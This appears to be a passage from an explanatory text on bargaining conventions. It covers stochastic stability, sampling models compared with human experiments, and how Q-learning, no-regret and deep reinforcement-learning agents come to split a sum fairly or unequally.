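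In one run with 100 agents, nearly everyone demanded half after 80 periods. A run from a different starting state led to what Axtell and colleagues call a *fractious* state, in which agents demanded either 30% or 70% and received only about a quarter of the sum on average. This is the counterpart of the mixture of 2s and 8s in which a single population can get stuck. The state lasted for more than a billion periods because agents who had met no one demanding half had no reason to try it.

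The researchers then gave each agent a visible label, dark or light. The label had no bearing on ability, preferences or memory, but agents remembered what dark and light opponents had demanded and responded to each group separately. Runs with 50 agents of each colour developed in several ways, depending on the starting state. In one, everyone shared equally after 150 periods. In another, agents shared equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70% when they met light ones. In a third, dark agents shared equally among themselves, while light agents gave way to dark ones and fought with each other.

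No agent in these runs is prejudiced, and each usually makes a best reply to her own experience. An unequal convention needs a way to tell agents apart, and the label provides one. If a few early meetings favour dark agents, light agents learn to expect high demands from them and give way, so dark agents learn to keep demanding more. In theory, equality within and between the groups is the only stochastically stable outcome when memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length.

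The relative size of the groups can determine which one gains. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, by Bruner, identified the *cultural Red King effect*, named after a biological theory in which the slower-evolving of two species can gain more. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and people meet at random, 90% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, while only 10% of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn to deal with the other group about nine times as fast as majority members do.

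The hawk–dove game shows how this can hurt them. Suppose that g is 0.3 and that half of each group insist at first. Insisting is the better choice only if fewer than 30% of the other group insist, so insisters in both groups start to give way. By the time only 30% of the minority insist, about 47% of the majority still do, because they learn more slowly. From then on, the majority do better by insisting and the minority do better by giving way, so the market settles on a convention that favours the majority.

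Fast learning can also be an advantage. If g is 0.7, insisting is the better choice at first, so the minority learns to insist sooner and the majority ends up giving way. Whether fast learning helps depends on which action is safer at the start.

Over a much longer period, small groups can have an advantage. In Naidu and colleagues' model, agents respond to the whole other group instead of a sample. If a group of 10 faces a group of 90, members of the smaller group observe 90 opponents and members of the larger group observe only 10, so it takes fewer mistakes to change the larger group's demands. If both sides' utilities equal their money, the lasting division of the demand game gives about 90% to the smaller group. Speed of learning affects which convention forms first, while the number of mistakes needed to leave a convention affects how long it lasts. These two effects can favour opposite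 groups.

### Whether the long run ever arrives

A society may never reach its stochastically stable convention. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, describe the common criticism that, when mistakes are rare enough, the time needed to escape the wrong convention grows exponentially with the size of the population.

Suppose that in the 2-5-8 game 1% of demands are random and the record holds 100 bargains. The chance that the record contains at least eight mistaken demands of 5 by sellers is about two in a billion. Even if it contains exactly eight, fewer than one in a million samples of 20 will include them all. The mistake count leaves out these sampling odds, but a real market would have to wait for such a sample.

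Axtell and colleagues found that, in their model with only ten agents and 10% of demands chosen at random, moving from the fractious state to equality took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 opponents, and about a million when they remembered 18. States in which one group dominated another and members of the weaker group also fought each other lasted too long for the researchers to measure systematically. They conclude that a society can remain at an unequal convention for its entire existence even when the model favours equality in theory.

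One reply is that people mostly deal with a few neighbours. Kreindler and Young describe earlier models in which a small, close-knit group can change its convention after a few mistakes and then keep to the new one, whatever outsiders do. This happens in many places at once, so the wait for a new convention does not grow with the population.

Kreindler and Young reply that mistakes need not be extremely rare. In their model, anyone can meet anyone else, and agents choose between an established option and a better one that benefits them only if the other person also uses it. Above a critical level of noise, the time until most people have adopted the better option stays bounded however large the population is. With an initial error rate of about 5%, this takes around 20 to 50 revisions per person. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof give general conditions under which a population reaches a set of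 states quickly and leaves it slowly. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) studies waiting times in games with more than two options.

The figure of 20 to 50 revisions comes from games with two options in which both players prefer the same convention, so it does not apply to bargaining, where buyers and sellers disagree about which convention is best. Agents in Kreindler and Young's main model also respond to the population's current behavior, while those in the class model rely on slowly changing memories of past opponents. Axtell and colleagues' run with 100 agents stayed in the fractious state even though agents departed from their best replies about 13% of the time.

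Very small samples shorten the wait more directly. Kreindler and Young cite a result by Sandholm that an option takes over from almost any starting state in which somebody uses it, provided it is the best reply to every sample that includes at least one user. In the 2-5-8 game, demanding 5 meets this condition with samples of two but not with samples of three, the size at which the unequal conventions become stable. Agents who look at two past demands can therefore reach the equal split without waiting for a rare run of mistakes, while agents who look at twenty may stay at an unequal convention for as long as the market exists.

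## How well sampling models fit people

Whether agents look at two past demands or three can change a market's outcome, so predicting that outcome requires knowing fairly exactly how many past bargains people use. Experiments can measure this, and can also test the models' assumption that people respond to a small sample as if it were accurate.

### Games with a single mixed equilibrium

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) had 108 groups of eight people play for 200 rounds. Each group played one of 12 games with two actions per player and only one equilibrium, in which both players randomize between their actions. In each group, four people always played one role and four the other, with anonymous, random matching between them.

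Selten and Chmura compared average behaviour with five predictions: Nash equilibrium, the rest points of action sampling and payoff sampling, *quantal response equilibrium* and *impulse balance equilibrium*. In quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisily but make fewer errors when errors reduce their payoff more. In impulse balance equilibrium, players shift towards the action that would have given a higher payoff last time, and they count losses double. Action sampling fitted best with samples of seven, and payoff sampling with six trials of each action. Impulse balance fitted best overall, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash.

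Part of that ranking came from computing errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected them in a comment and found that Nash equilibrium fitted clearly worst, while the other four theories did about equally well. In their reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but still ranked both sampling theories ahead of quantal response. They granted that the tests do not strongly distinguish between the four.

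The two sampling rules fit the experiments equally well but predict different bargaining outcomes. If everyone has the fitted sample size, action sampling predicts no failed deals in the hawk–dove game, while payoff sampling can predict many. The experiments could not show which prediction is right because they used games with one mixed equilibrium, which have no conventions for players to settle on.

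The fitted sample sizes don't narrow down the predicted outcomes much either. Arigapudi and colleagues take Brunner's results to favour samples of 3 to 12, roughly what short-term memory can hold. But Selten and colleagues point out that Brunner's estimates ran from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling, depending on the data set. Both ranges include samples of 1, 2 and 3, which together cover nearly every outcome the demand game can have.

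### Subjects who saw two or seven past actions

In an experiment described in Xu's *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2023), Lyu, Li and Xu set the sample size themselves instead of estimating it. Groups of 14 students played a coordination game with three conventions, worth 20, 24 and 30 to each player. Everyone started at the convention worth 20. In each of 80 ten-second rounds, a student saw a random sample of the others' latest actions and could change her own. The sample contained two actions in four groups and seven in another four.

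In simulations of action sampling with samples of two, a single deviation moved a group from the worst convention to the middle one 84% of the time, and from the middle one to the best 82% of the time. With samples of seven, a single deviation caused the first move in 1.6% of runs and the second in none. Action sampling therefore predicts that groups with the smaller samples would reach the best convention, while the others would stop at the middle one or never leave the worst.

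Individual choices fitted the rule fairly well. Students made the best reply to their sample 77% of the time with two observations and 76% with seven, which accounts of the experiment often round to 80%. The prediction for groups failed. All four groups with samples of seven reached the best convention, but only two of the four with samples of two did, and the other two stopped at the middle one. If sample size made no difference, a split that uneven among eight groups would still arise by chance about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that larger samples help. It is much stronger evidence against a prediction that all four groups with one sample size would reach the best convention and none with the other would.

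The 77% is also less impressive than it sounds. Once a group has settled, the best reply is to repeat one's last choice, so a student who always did that would score well.

Xu gives two reasons for the failure. Some students deviated on purpose to lead the group to a better convention, and they did so more when others could see more. Students with samples of two also reacted more slowly to changes in what they saw, as if they knew that two observations are weak evidence. The second reason is a bigger problem for bargaining models, in which small samples matter because people overreact to them.

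Deliberate leadership may matter less when the two sides want different conventions, as buyers and sellers do. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large coordination game of this kind. Players' behaviour was highly consistent with short-sighted best reply. Their departures from it became rarer over time and differed between the two groups, which fits models of intentional mistakes better than models of random ones.

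### Hawk–dove play and a test that would separate the theories

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested the standard prediction for the hawk–dove game with two populations. Participants' screens showed exactly what each action would currently earn against the entire other population. The populations moved to the unequal convention. According to Arigapudi and colleagues, Benndorf and co-authors (2016) got the same result with a similar display. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) also found play close to that convention in some versions of the game, but collusive play in others.

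These results confirm the theory of well-informed players, but they are not evidence against sampling, because subjects saw exact payoffs and did not have to sample. Subjects can still make errors with this information. In a different game that also displayed exact payoffs, Stephenson (2019) found that 10–20% of subjects switched from better-paying strategies to worse ones.

The obvious next step is to change only what people see. Arigapudi and colleagues propose showing each subject the behaviour of her own opponent and nothing else. With g = 0.85, the predictions for several kinds of feedback are far enough apart to test:

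| What subjects see | Who insists | Deals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Current payoffs against the whole other side | One side only | None |
| Three opponents' actions, for everyone | One side only | None |
| One opponent's action for 60% of subjects, five for 40% | 60% of each side | 37% |
| Earnings from two past plays of each action | 58% of each side | 33% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative because they differ only in the spread of sample sizes. The game, the payoffs and the type of feedback are the same. A taste for fairness would affect both rows alike, and private information could not affect either, because the experimenter announces the payoffs. If breakdown became common only in the third row, that would support action sampling, which predicts this difference, over the other two explanations.

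Memory could undermine the design, because a subject who sees one opponent per round and remembers them all soon has a sample of twenty. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest rotating several games and reminding subjects only of what their last opponent in the current game did. Many subjects would then rely on that single observation, while a few would remember more.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

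*On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) summarises four decades of experiments. Average offers are typically 40–50% of the sum, and responders often reject lower ones. Offers settle just below half when the game is repeated.

Payoff sampling in the ultimatum minigame explains why some high offers last, but not why people make so many. Even if the low offer is a tenth of the sum, agents using two to five trials reach states where the average offer is only 18–31% of the sum. Imitation with mistakes also predicts offers that are too low, the most common being 22.5%.

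Refusals allow a closer check. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students* compares Kenyan farmers with American students:

| Share offered | Farmers who refuse | Students who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 42% |
| 20% | 90% | 35% |
| 30% | 48% | 15% |
| 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Under payoff sampling, fewer than half of responders should refuse a low offer, however small it is. The students' refusal rate stays within that limit, but the farmers' is far above it. With two trials, refusals of 30% offers should also disappear, yet nearly half of the farmers refused them. Accepting an offer of nothing pays the same as refusing it, so payoff samplers who break ties at random would split evenly, but every responder refused.

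A dislike of unfairness explains all of this easily. It also fits experiments in Papua New Guinea, where responders commonly turned down offers of more than half, either because they disliked unequal outcomes in their own favour or because a large gift would have put them in debt. Sampling models also have difficulty explaining the differences between communities. Rural Missourians refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers, and almost every proposer there offered half. The payoffs were the same everywhere, so a sampling model would need different sample sizes or different histories to produce such gaps.

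Fairness and learning can both explain why offers fall when two responders compete for one offer. Each responder refuses less often, and the average accepted offer falls from 43% to 26%. CORE Econ explains that a refusal no longer punishes the proposer if the other responder accepts. Payoff sampling also predicts lower offers, because a low offer now fails only if both responders refuse, which is very unlikely when refusers are rare. A few refusers can no longer push proposers towards offering half, and the unfair equilibrium becomes stable even with two trials.

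The model fits the evidence on stakes less well. Under payoff sampling, scaling up every payoff has no effect, but Slonim and Roth found fewer rejections at higher stakes. Andersen and co-authors, in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), used much larger sums and found that rejections of proportionally equal offers approached zero as stakes rose. This result also conflicts with Lahkar and Mahanta's claim that higher stakes favour high offers, because proposers risk less by making a low offer when responders rarely reject it. People who care about both fairness and money would behave as Andersen's responders did, because rejecting a tenth of a large sum is expensive.

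### Whether proposers can learn the best offer

Offering 40% earned farmers the most money, an average of 58% of the sum, and half of the farmers offered that much. The students' most common offer, 30%, was also their most profitable. These proposers seem to have known roughly what others in their community would accept.

Brenner and Vriend (2006) had people make offers to a computer that had fixed odds of accepting and did not learn. The proposers had little reason to be fair to a machine, but they still failed to settle on the most profitable offer. The researchers concluded that finding it is a hard learning problem.

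Qi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 634 students over 200 rounds, using a sum of 200 and four possible offers:

| Offer | Chance that the computer accepts | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 66 |
| 100 | 55% | 55 |
| 150 | 70% | 35 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 |

Students who had to discover the odds offered 91 on average, and 88.5 in the last 50 rounds. Payoff sampling matches this surprisingly well if the agent tries each offer once. She picks 50 if it succeeds, because no other offer can pay as much. If 50 fails but 100 succeeds, she picks 100, and so on. Her average offer is 89. With two trials of each offer, it would be 78.

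The other students saw the odds on their screens in every round, so they had nothing to learn. A payoff-maximiser would have offered 50 every time, but they offered 74 on average, overshooting the best offer by 24. The students without the odds overshot it by 41, so having to learn how the responder behaves doesn't explain about 60% of their excess. The close match with payoff sampling is therefore probably at least partly a coincidence. Strongly risk-averse students offered more, and so did those who failed a separate test of handling probabilities.

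In that test, students guessed ten times whether a number would be 1 or 0, where 1 had a known probability of 70%. Guessing 1 every time is best, and 48% of the students did so. The others guessed 1 in 78% of rounds, which is also the rate expected of someone who imagines three random draws each round and guesses the number that comes up more often.

Wolff and Folli (2024) suggest that something like this happens in games. In a game with four actions, their subjects made the best reply only about 68% of the time, and more information did not raise the rate. A model in which players sample from their own beliefs fit the data well. If that is right, sample size may depend partly on the person and not just on the record available to her, so a bargainer given two hundred past deals might still act on only three.

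### Used cars and houses

Larsen (2021) studied wholesale used-car auctions in which the highest bid fell short of the seller's reserve price and the two sides then bargained. About 35% of these negotiations failed. Arigapudi and colleagues put the resulting loss at 12–23% of the possible gains from trade in their 2023 working paper, and at 15–20% in the version accepted for publication. They consider the failures consistent with a stable mixed state.

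The figure of 35% is close to the 33% and 37% that sampling models give for g = 0.85, but the match is weak evidence for the models. Nobody has measured g or the sample sizes in these auctions, and with g = 0.15 the same mixture of agents loses 16% of deals. The 35% also leaves out all the cars that met their reserve price, where agreement was easy. Finally, the model requires many poorly informed traders, which wholesale auctions are unlikely to have, because their buyers are mostly dealers, whom Arigapudi and colleagues describe as having large samples.

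Private information is the usual explanation for failed talks. A seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay may hold out for too much and lose a deal that would have suited both. Larsen attributes only a small part of the loss to the inefficiency that incomplete information makes unavoidable. Sampling errors could explain some of the rest, but so could private information, since actual bargaining can waste far more than the unavoidable minimum.

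Koster and Rouwendal found that many Dutch house sellers set list prices so low that they would maximise profit only for someone with an annual discount rate of up to 50%. Poorly informed sellers in the hawk–dove model make the same mistake when they give way although insisting would bring a higher payoff. But a seller who needs money quickly, or who dreads months of viewings, would also set a low price.

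The Dutch data do not include the type of seller, so we cannot tell whether the low prices come from people with little experience. Genesove and Mayer (2001) found that list prices differed systematically between owner-occupiers and investors, but those groups differ in more than experience. A more direct test would be to follow individual traders and check whether those with few past deals change their prices after one unusual sale, while those with many do not.

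## Reinforcement learners in bargaining games

Researchers can only infer how many past deals a person draws on, but when a bargaining program learns from its own results, the programmer sets that number, usually without thinking of it as a sample size. Most such programs use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned the most reward. The simplest form of reinforcement learning needs no more information than payoff sampling.

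### Q-learning and the length of its memory

*Q-learning* is one of the standard methods. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise (a *state*) and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. In most rounds the agent picks the action with the highest value in the current row. It then updates the cell it has just used:

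new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × highest value in the next row).

The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The *discount factor* γ, from 0 to just under 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The *exploration rate* ε is the probability that the agent ignores the table and acts at random. Suppose a seller's program has an estimate of 4 for demanding 5, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0. If the deal goes through, the reward is 5 and the estimate rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. If it fails, the reward is 0 and the estimate drops to 3.6.

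Every update multiplies the weight of all earlier payoffs by 1 − α. When α is 0.1, the latest payoff has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to α/(2 − α), whereas the squared weights in a plain average of n payoffs add up to 1/n. The estimate is therefore as noisy as a plain average of

(2 − α)/α

independent payoffs, which is 19 when α is 0.1. A learning rate of 0.5 corresponds to three payoffs, and one of 0.9 to barely more than one.

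This conversion holds when the agent makes the same choice repeatedly and γ is 0. In a table with many rows, the 19 payoffs all come from a single cell, and the agent may need thousands of rounds to collect them. When γ is above 0, each update also includes an estimate from another cell, so errors spread through the table.

### When a bad result ends the testing

A payoff sampler tries every option before choosing, but a Q-learner learns only from the payoffs of the actions it takes, so it can go a long time without choosing a good option.

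In an ultimatum minigame with a sum of 10, a proposer program can offer 1 or 5. If 80% of responders accept the low offer, it earns the proposer 7.2 on average, while the high offer always earns 5. The program starts with the estimated value of both offers at 5, a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0. If it tries the low offer first and is refused, the estimated value of that offer falls to 4.5. The program then offers 5, earns 5, and keeps making that offer except when it explores. With an exploration rate of 1%, it makes the low offer about once in 200 rounds. A single acceptance raises that offer's value only to 4.95, so the program needs at least two acceptances before it switches to the low offer, which takes roughly 600 rounds on average.

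With two trials of each offer, 36% of payoff samplers would make the same mistake, giving up the low offer after meeting a refusal. But a sampler samples afresh at her next revision and has a 64% chance of getting it right. The Q-learner's mistake lasts because the program has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

A program that overrates an option, by contrast, keeps choosing it and so corrects its estimate. Learning only from chosen options therefore favours reliable payoffs over risky ones with a higher average. Even a program that has correctly learned to value the low offer at 7.2 will abandon it after four refusals in a row. This bias makes proposers in the ultimatum game fairer, because generous offers are the reliable option. In the demand game, the reliable option is to ask for little, so the same bias makes players give in.

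### Earlier models of learning from one's own payoffs

Economists studied simpler rules of this kind well before anyone applied Q-learning to bargaining. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, gave each strategy a *propensity*. A player adds each payoff to the propensity of the strategy that earned it, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. As the propensities grow, each new payoff changes these probabilities less, so learning is fast at first and then slows down, as it does in people. A refusal leaves a strategy's propensity unchanged, so a player can keep testing the strategy after one unlucky trial.

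Roth and Erev ran several versions of this rule on an ultimatum game with a sum of 10, in which proposers demand between 1 and 9 for themselves. One version drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In another, players give part of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, which keeps them experimenting, and lose 0.1% of every propensity per round. The table shows the proposer's most common demand after 100,000 rounds, in 100 runs with random starting propensities:

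| Most common demand | Runs that drop rare strategies | Runs with experimentation and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 42 | 8 |
| 8 or 9 | 22 | 92 |

Roth and Erev extended five runs of the version with forgetting to a million rounds, and all five reached the subgame-perfect demand of 9. But the versions hardly differed in the first 10,000 rounds, which is more than any human subject plays. Roth and Erev conclude that the medium term is a better guide to behaviour than the long-run limit.

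The human data come from four countries, where people played ten rounds against changing opponents. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was half the sum. By the tenth, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia but 60% in Israel, while in Japan 55% and 60% were the most common. Simulations that started from each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way. In a market game with nine competing buyers, the same learning rule moved quickly to an extreme division, as people did. Matching behaviour in both games is better evidence for learning than a good fit to one would be, though the model takes the countries' different starting points as given.

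In *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange*, Nax (2015) gave players even less information. They repeat a demand game knowing only their own demands and payoffs. If a player's last demand succeeded, the player occasionally asks for one step more. If it failed, the player may ask for one step less, with a probability proportional to the size of the demand.

Suppose two players demand 8 and 2 out of 10 and change their demands in steps of 1. Both are equally likely to ask for more. If the weaker player does, the demands are 8 and 3, and the stronger player is the first to back down with probability 8/11. If the stronger player does, the demands are 9 and 2, and the weaker player is the first to back down with probability 2/11. The next change in the division is therefore four times as likely to reduce the inequality as to increase it. Nax proves that when the steps are small,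 players split the sum almost equally most of the time, however they start. He assumes that players ask for more much less often than they back down, so few deals fail. With two players and steps of 1% of the sum, fewer than 2% of rounds fail in the long run under his assumptions.

The equality arises because larger demands are more likely than smaller ones to shrink after a failure. Without this difference, the players would have no tendency to move towards the middle. Nax justifies the rule with experiments in which people react more strongly to larger disappointments.

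### Two Q-learners and a sum to divide

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had pairs of Q-learners play the ultimatum game, swapping roles every round. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 out of a sum of 1, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as the least it would accept. Each player had a separate table for each role, with nine rows, one for each combination of offer and threshold in the previous round. In the main example, α was 0.1, γ was 0.9 and ε was 0.01. Each pair played 100 million rounds before the researchers measured its behaviour over another 1,000.

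At these settings, most pairs end up splitting the sum equally. The proportion depends on the size of the low offer. When it is 0.1, nearly all offers and thresholds are 0.5. When it is 0.25, about 80% are 0.5 and almost all the others are low. When it is 0.45, equal and low offers are about equally common.

The pairs reach this outcome in two stages. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds, they stop making choices that lead to failed deals. Responders give up the threshold of 0.8, which fails most often, and proposers stop offering 0.8 once they find that less is enough. Three combinations remain: an offer of half to a responder who insists on half, a low offer to a responder who accepts it, and an offer of half to a responder who would have taken less.

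In the second stage, proposers lower their offers to responders who would accept less. Some of these responders then try insisting on half. Either the proposer gives in and the pair moves to an equal split, or the responder gives up and the low offer stays. After that, exploration rarely changes a pair's behaviour. The 80% is therefore mostly the share of pairs that have settled on an equal split, rather than how often each pair splits equally.

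The discount factor explains why a responder that cares only about its own payoff would hold out. In the version with fixed roles, which gave very similar results, a responder that gets 0.3 in every round can expect a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If it refuses once and then gets 0.5 in every later round, the total is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Holding out gives a higher total as long as the proposer gives in after no more than four refusals. If the low offer is 0.45, accepting it in every round also gives 4.5, so even one refusal gains nothing. The responder only finds that higher payoffs tend to follow its refusals, and does not predict how its partner will learn, as programs designed to shape their opponents do.

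When γ is 0.1, the same refusal is worth about 0.06, compared with 0.33 for accepting, and the simulated pairs settle on low offers. A high learning rate also undermines fairness. When α and γ are both 0.9, players forget so quickly that their behaviour becomes erratic, and equal splits coexist with low offers. High offers survive here because the learners remember a lot and care about the future, whereas under payoff sampling they survived because people were misled by small samples. Once a pair has settled, hardly any deals fail.

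Zheng and colleagues conclude that payoff-seeking alone is enough to explain fairness in people. Like payoff sampling, their model shows that high offers don't require a taste for fairness, but it is a weaker explanation of the experiments. A responder in these simulations refuses because the same partner will make the next offer. In many ultimatum experiments, people meet a stranger each time, so refusing can't get them a better offer from the same person later. The researchers also placed 50 learners in a line, each bargaining with two neighbours, and found more than 80% fair behaviour, but every learner met the same neighbours throughout and kept a separate table for each. The first stage alone also takes 300 times as many rounds as the 200 that students played in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

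The learners also get more information than human players do. After an offer of half, the proposer's next row depends on whether the responder would have accepted 0.3, but a human proposer sees only that the responder accepted half.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested a proposer whose state was only its own last offer. When both players pursued only payoffs, fairness vanished and nearly all offers and thresholds were low. The proposer enters the same state whether the responder accepted or refused its low offer, so it cannot learn a separate reply to a refusal. The equal splits in the earlier study therefore depend on what the programmer includes in the proposer's state, as well as on patience and memory.

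In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) list the choice of state among the field's main unsolved problems. They describe another ultimatum study, in which learners on a grid raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. In that study, long memory and patience again made outcomes fairer. They acknowledge that few experiments with people have directly tested these models' assumptions, and that other learning rules may produce the same patterns.

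### Fairness written into the reward

In their main model, Zhang and colleagues gave both players a second objective. Each keeps one table for payoffs and another for fairness, which records a reward r whenever the two players earn the same amount. A player chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value,

where ω is the weight on fairness. Roles are fixed, the proposer again sees the last offer and threshold, and the other settings are those of the 2024 study. With r at 0.2, the results were as follows:

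| Weight on fairness (ω) | Proposer's offers | Responder's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 85% half, the rest low | About 85% half, the rest low |
| 0.2 | Mostly half, a few low | Mostly half, a few low |
| 0.5 | Half | Mostly low |
| 0.8 | Half | Mostly half |
| Close to 1 | Half | All three about equally common |

Oddly, at ω = 0.5 a stronger concern for fairness makes responders more willing to accept unfair offers. Zhang and colleagues call these responders "forgiving". The proposer now offers half for its own reasons, so the responder no longer has to refuse low offers to make it do so. Low offers occur only when the proposer explores. Accepting one brings an immediate reward of 0.3 × (1 − ω), while refusing leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and brings 0.2 × ω. Accepting is better only when ω is below 0.6, which fits the change between the rows for 0.5 and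 0.8.

The same feature of the reward causes deals to fail when ω is close to 1. A responder rewarded only for equality gets the same reward from a failed deal as from an equal split, because the payoffs are equal in both. It picks the threshold of 0.8 about a third of the time and so rejects offers of half, and about a third of deals fail.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the fairness objective to the responder alone, again using the proposer that sees only its last offer. This was enough to change the outcome from low offers to equal splits as the weight on fairness rose.

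Someone who watched only the offers could hardly distinguish a pair with ω at 0 from one with ω at 0.2, but the two sources of fairness would respond differently to a change in conditions. Equality that comes from payoff-seeking disappears if the players become impatient or the proposer sees less. The experiment with the responder's objective shows that equality can survive when the proposer sees less if the designer rewards it directly.

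A designer who adds fairness to the reward must decide what counts as fair, for example by choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser" and adds that designers usually don't state what each player gets if talks fail.

### Low regret and unequal shares

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy against the opponent's actual moves. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does.

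Zero regret does not protect a learner from very unequal bargains. Suppose a proposer offers 1 out of 10 for 100 rounds and the responder accepts every time, earning 100 in total. No fixed threshold would have earned more against those offers, and a threshold of 5 would have earned nothing, so the responder's regret is zero. The proposer's regret is also zero if the responder would have refused anything lower. An equal split in every round can also leave both with zero regret.

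Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so if 20 refusals would have led the proposer to offer 5 from then on, regret does not include the missed gain. The patient Q-learners in *Decoding fairness* do take such gains into account, which is why some of them keep refusing low offers.

Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, studied an algorithm of this family in wage bargaining between a firm and a job candidate. In each round, the algorithm calculates what every strategy would have earned against all the opponent's past moves. It then subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy and picks the strategy with the highest result. It therefore resembles an action sampler with a complete record, and the results cannot be due to options it never tried.

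In the one-round version, an ultimatum game, Kamp and Fish prove that the learners settle on an offer equal to the smallest of three numbers: the firm's first offer, the candidate's first threshold and the candidate's reference threshold. If these are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, the candidate gets a quarter of the gain from then on. The candidate learns to accept whatever the firm offers, and the firm never has a reason to offer more. The split is equal only if the smallest number is one half.

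When the candidate can make a counteroffer in a second round, over a sum worth 10% less, starting values can favour either side. In one example, with shares in sixteenths, a firm begins by offering each of two equally qualified candidates half. The first candidate, who starts out willing to accept almost nothing and to offer the firm everything in the second round, ends up with 1/16. The second, who starts out insisting on nearly everything and planning to offer the firm very little, ends up with 15/16. In simulations with a range of other starting values, the learners always reached an equilibrium within 300 rounds, and it was usually unequal.

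Kamp and Fish prove the no-regret guarantee for a version with a different penalty and slower learning than the one that produces these unequal results. This difference matters little here because, once both learners have settled on an equilibrium, each makes a best reply in every round. Their total regret therefore stops growing, and their average regret falls towards zero. The tie-breaking method is the more important limitation because it affects where the learners settle. These examples don't predict how large the inequality would be in actual hiring software.

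### From tables to networks

A table with nine rows is enough for three offers and three thresholds, but not for a negotiation over several goods whose value to the other side is unknown. *Deep reinforcement learning* replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the situation, even if that situation did not occur in its training.

In *deep Q-learning*, we can no longer infer the size of the sample from the learning rate. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports choosing a deep Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.005 for bargaining experiments with people, because it had the highest returns of the independent learners and also scored best on joint payoffs. That rate would mean averaging over 399 payoffs in a table, but in a network it scales a change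 to weights that many estimates share. The effect of a refusal on the value of an offer then depends on the network's structure and on how often training reuses the same experience.

When a learner uses a neural network, one unlucky trial can change its estimates for several offers. In the earlier example, the refusal of an offer of 1 lowered the value of that offer alone, but a network may also lower its estimates for 1.1 and 1.5. This can spread a mistake across a range of offers. It can also correct one, since a success with 1.5 may raise the estimate for 1 without another test. Roth and Erev's model includes a limited form of this, in which part of each payoff also reinforces neighbouring strategies.

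Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning methods have no general guarantee of convergence when the learner doesn't store its values in a table, and that results are sensitive to starting values and technical settings. Even with a table, the usual guarantee assumes a fixed environment, and an opponent who is also learning changes the environment. The fair outcomes in *Decoding fairness* are therefore simulation results for one small table. Zheng and colleagues suggested using deep learning to allow any offer between 0 and 1, but did not test it.

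*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides some older evidence for the same pattern. Networks that trained against each other on two simple games began with low offers and moved towards equal ones, which the other side accepted more often. In one case, the first player ended up offering a tenth 47% of the time and half 53% of the time. The Q-learning pairs, by contrast, mostly settle on one division.

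*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses deep Q-networks in a game where two players divide a pool of items, each knowing only their own valuations. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. The method has to find good strategies from a fixed record of past play, which is very unlikely to cover everything the players could do. The learner cannot explore, so it has to guess what a demand would earn if the record doesn't include it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to language models, training a proposer against a fixed responder.

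Features of the game still matter when learners use networks instead of tables. Suppose two players take turns proposing a split, and each rejection multiplies the value of the sum by δ. In equilibrium the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the sum, which is 67% when δ is 0.5, 53% when it is 0.9 and just over 50% when it is 0.99. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that training cannot remove this advantage. A programmer who picks a discount factor to make training run smoothly may therefore also change how much more the first proposer gets.

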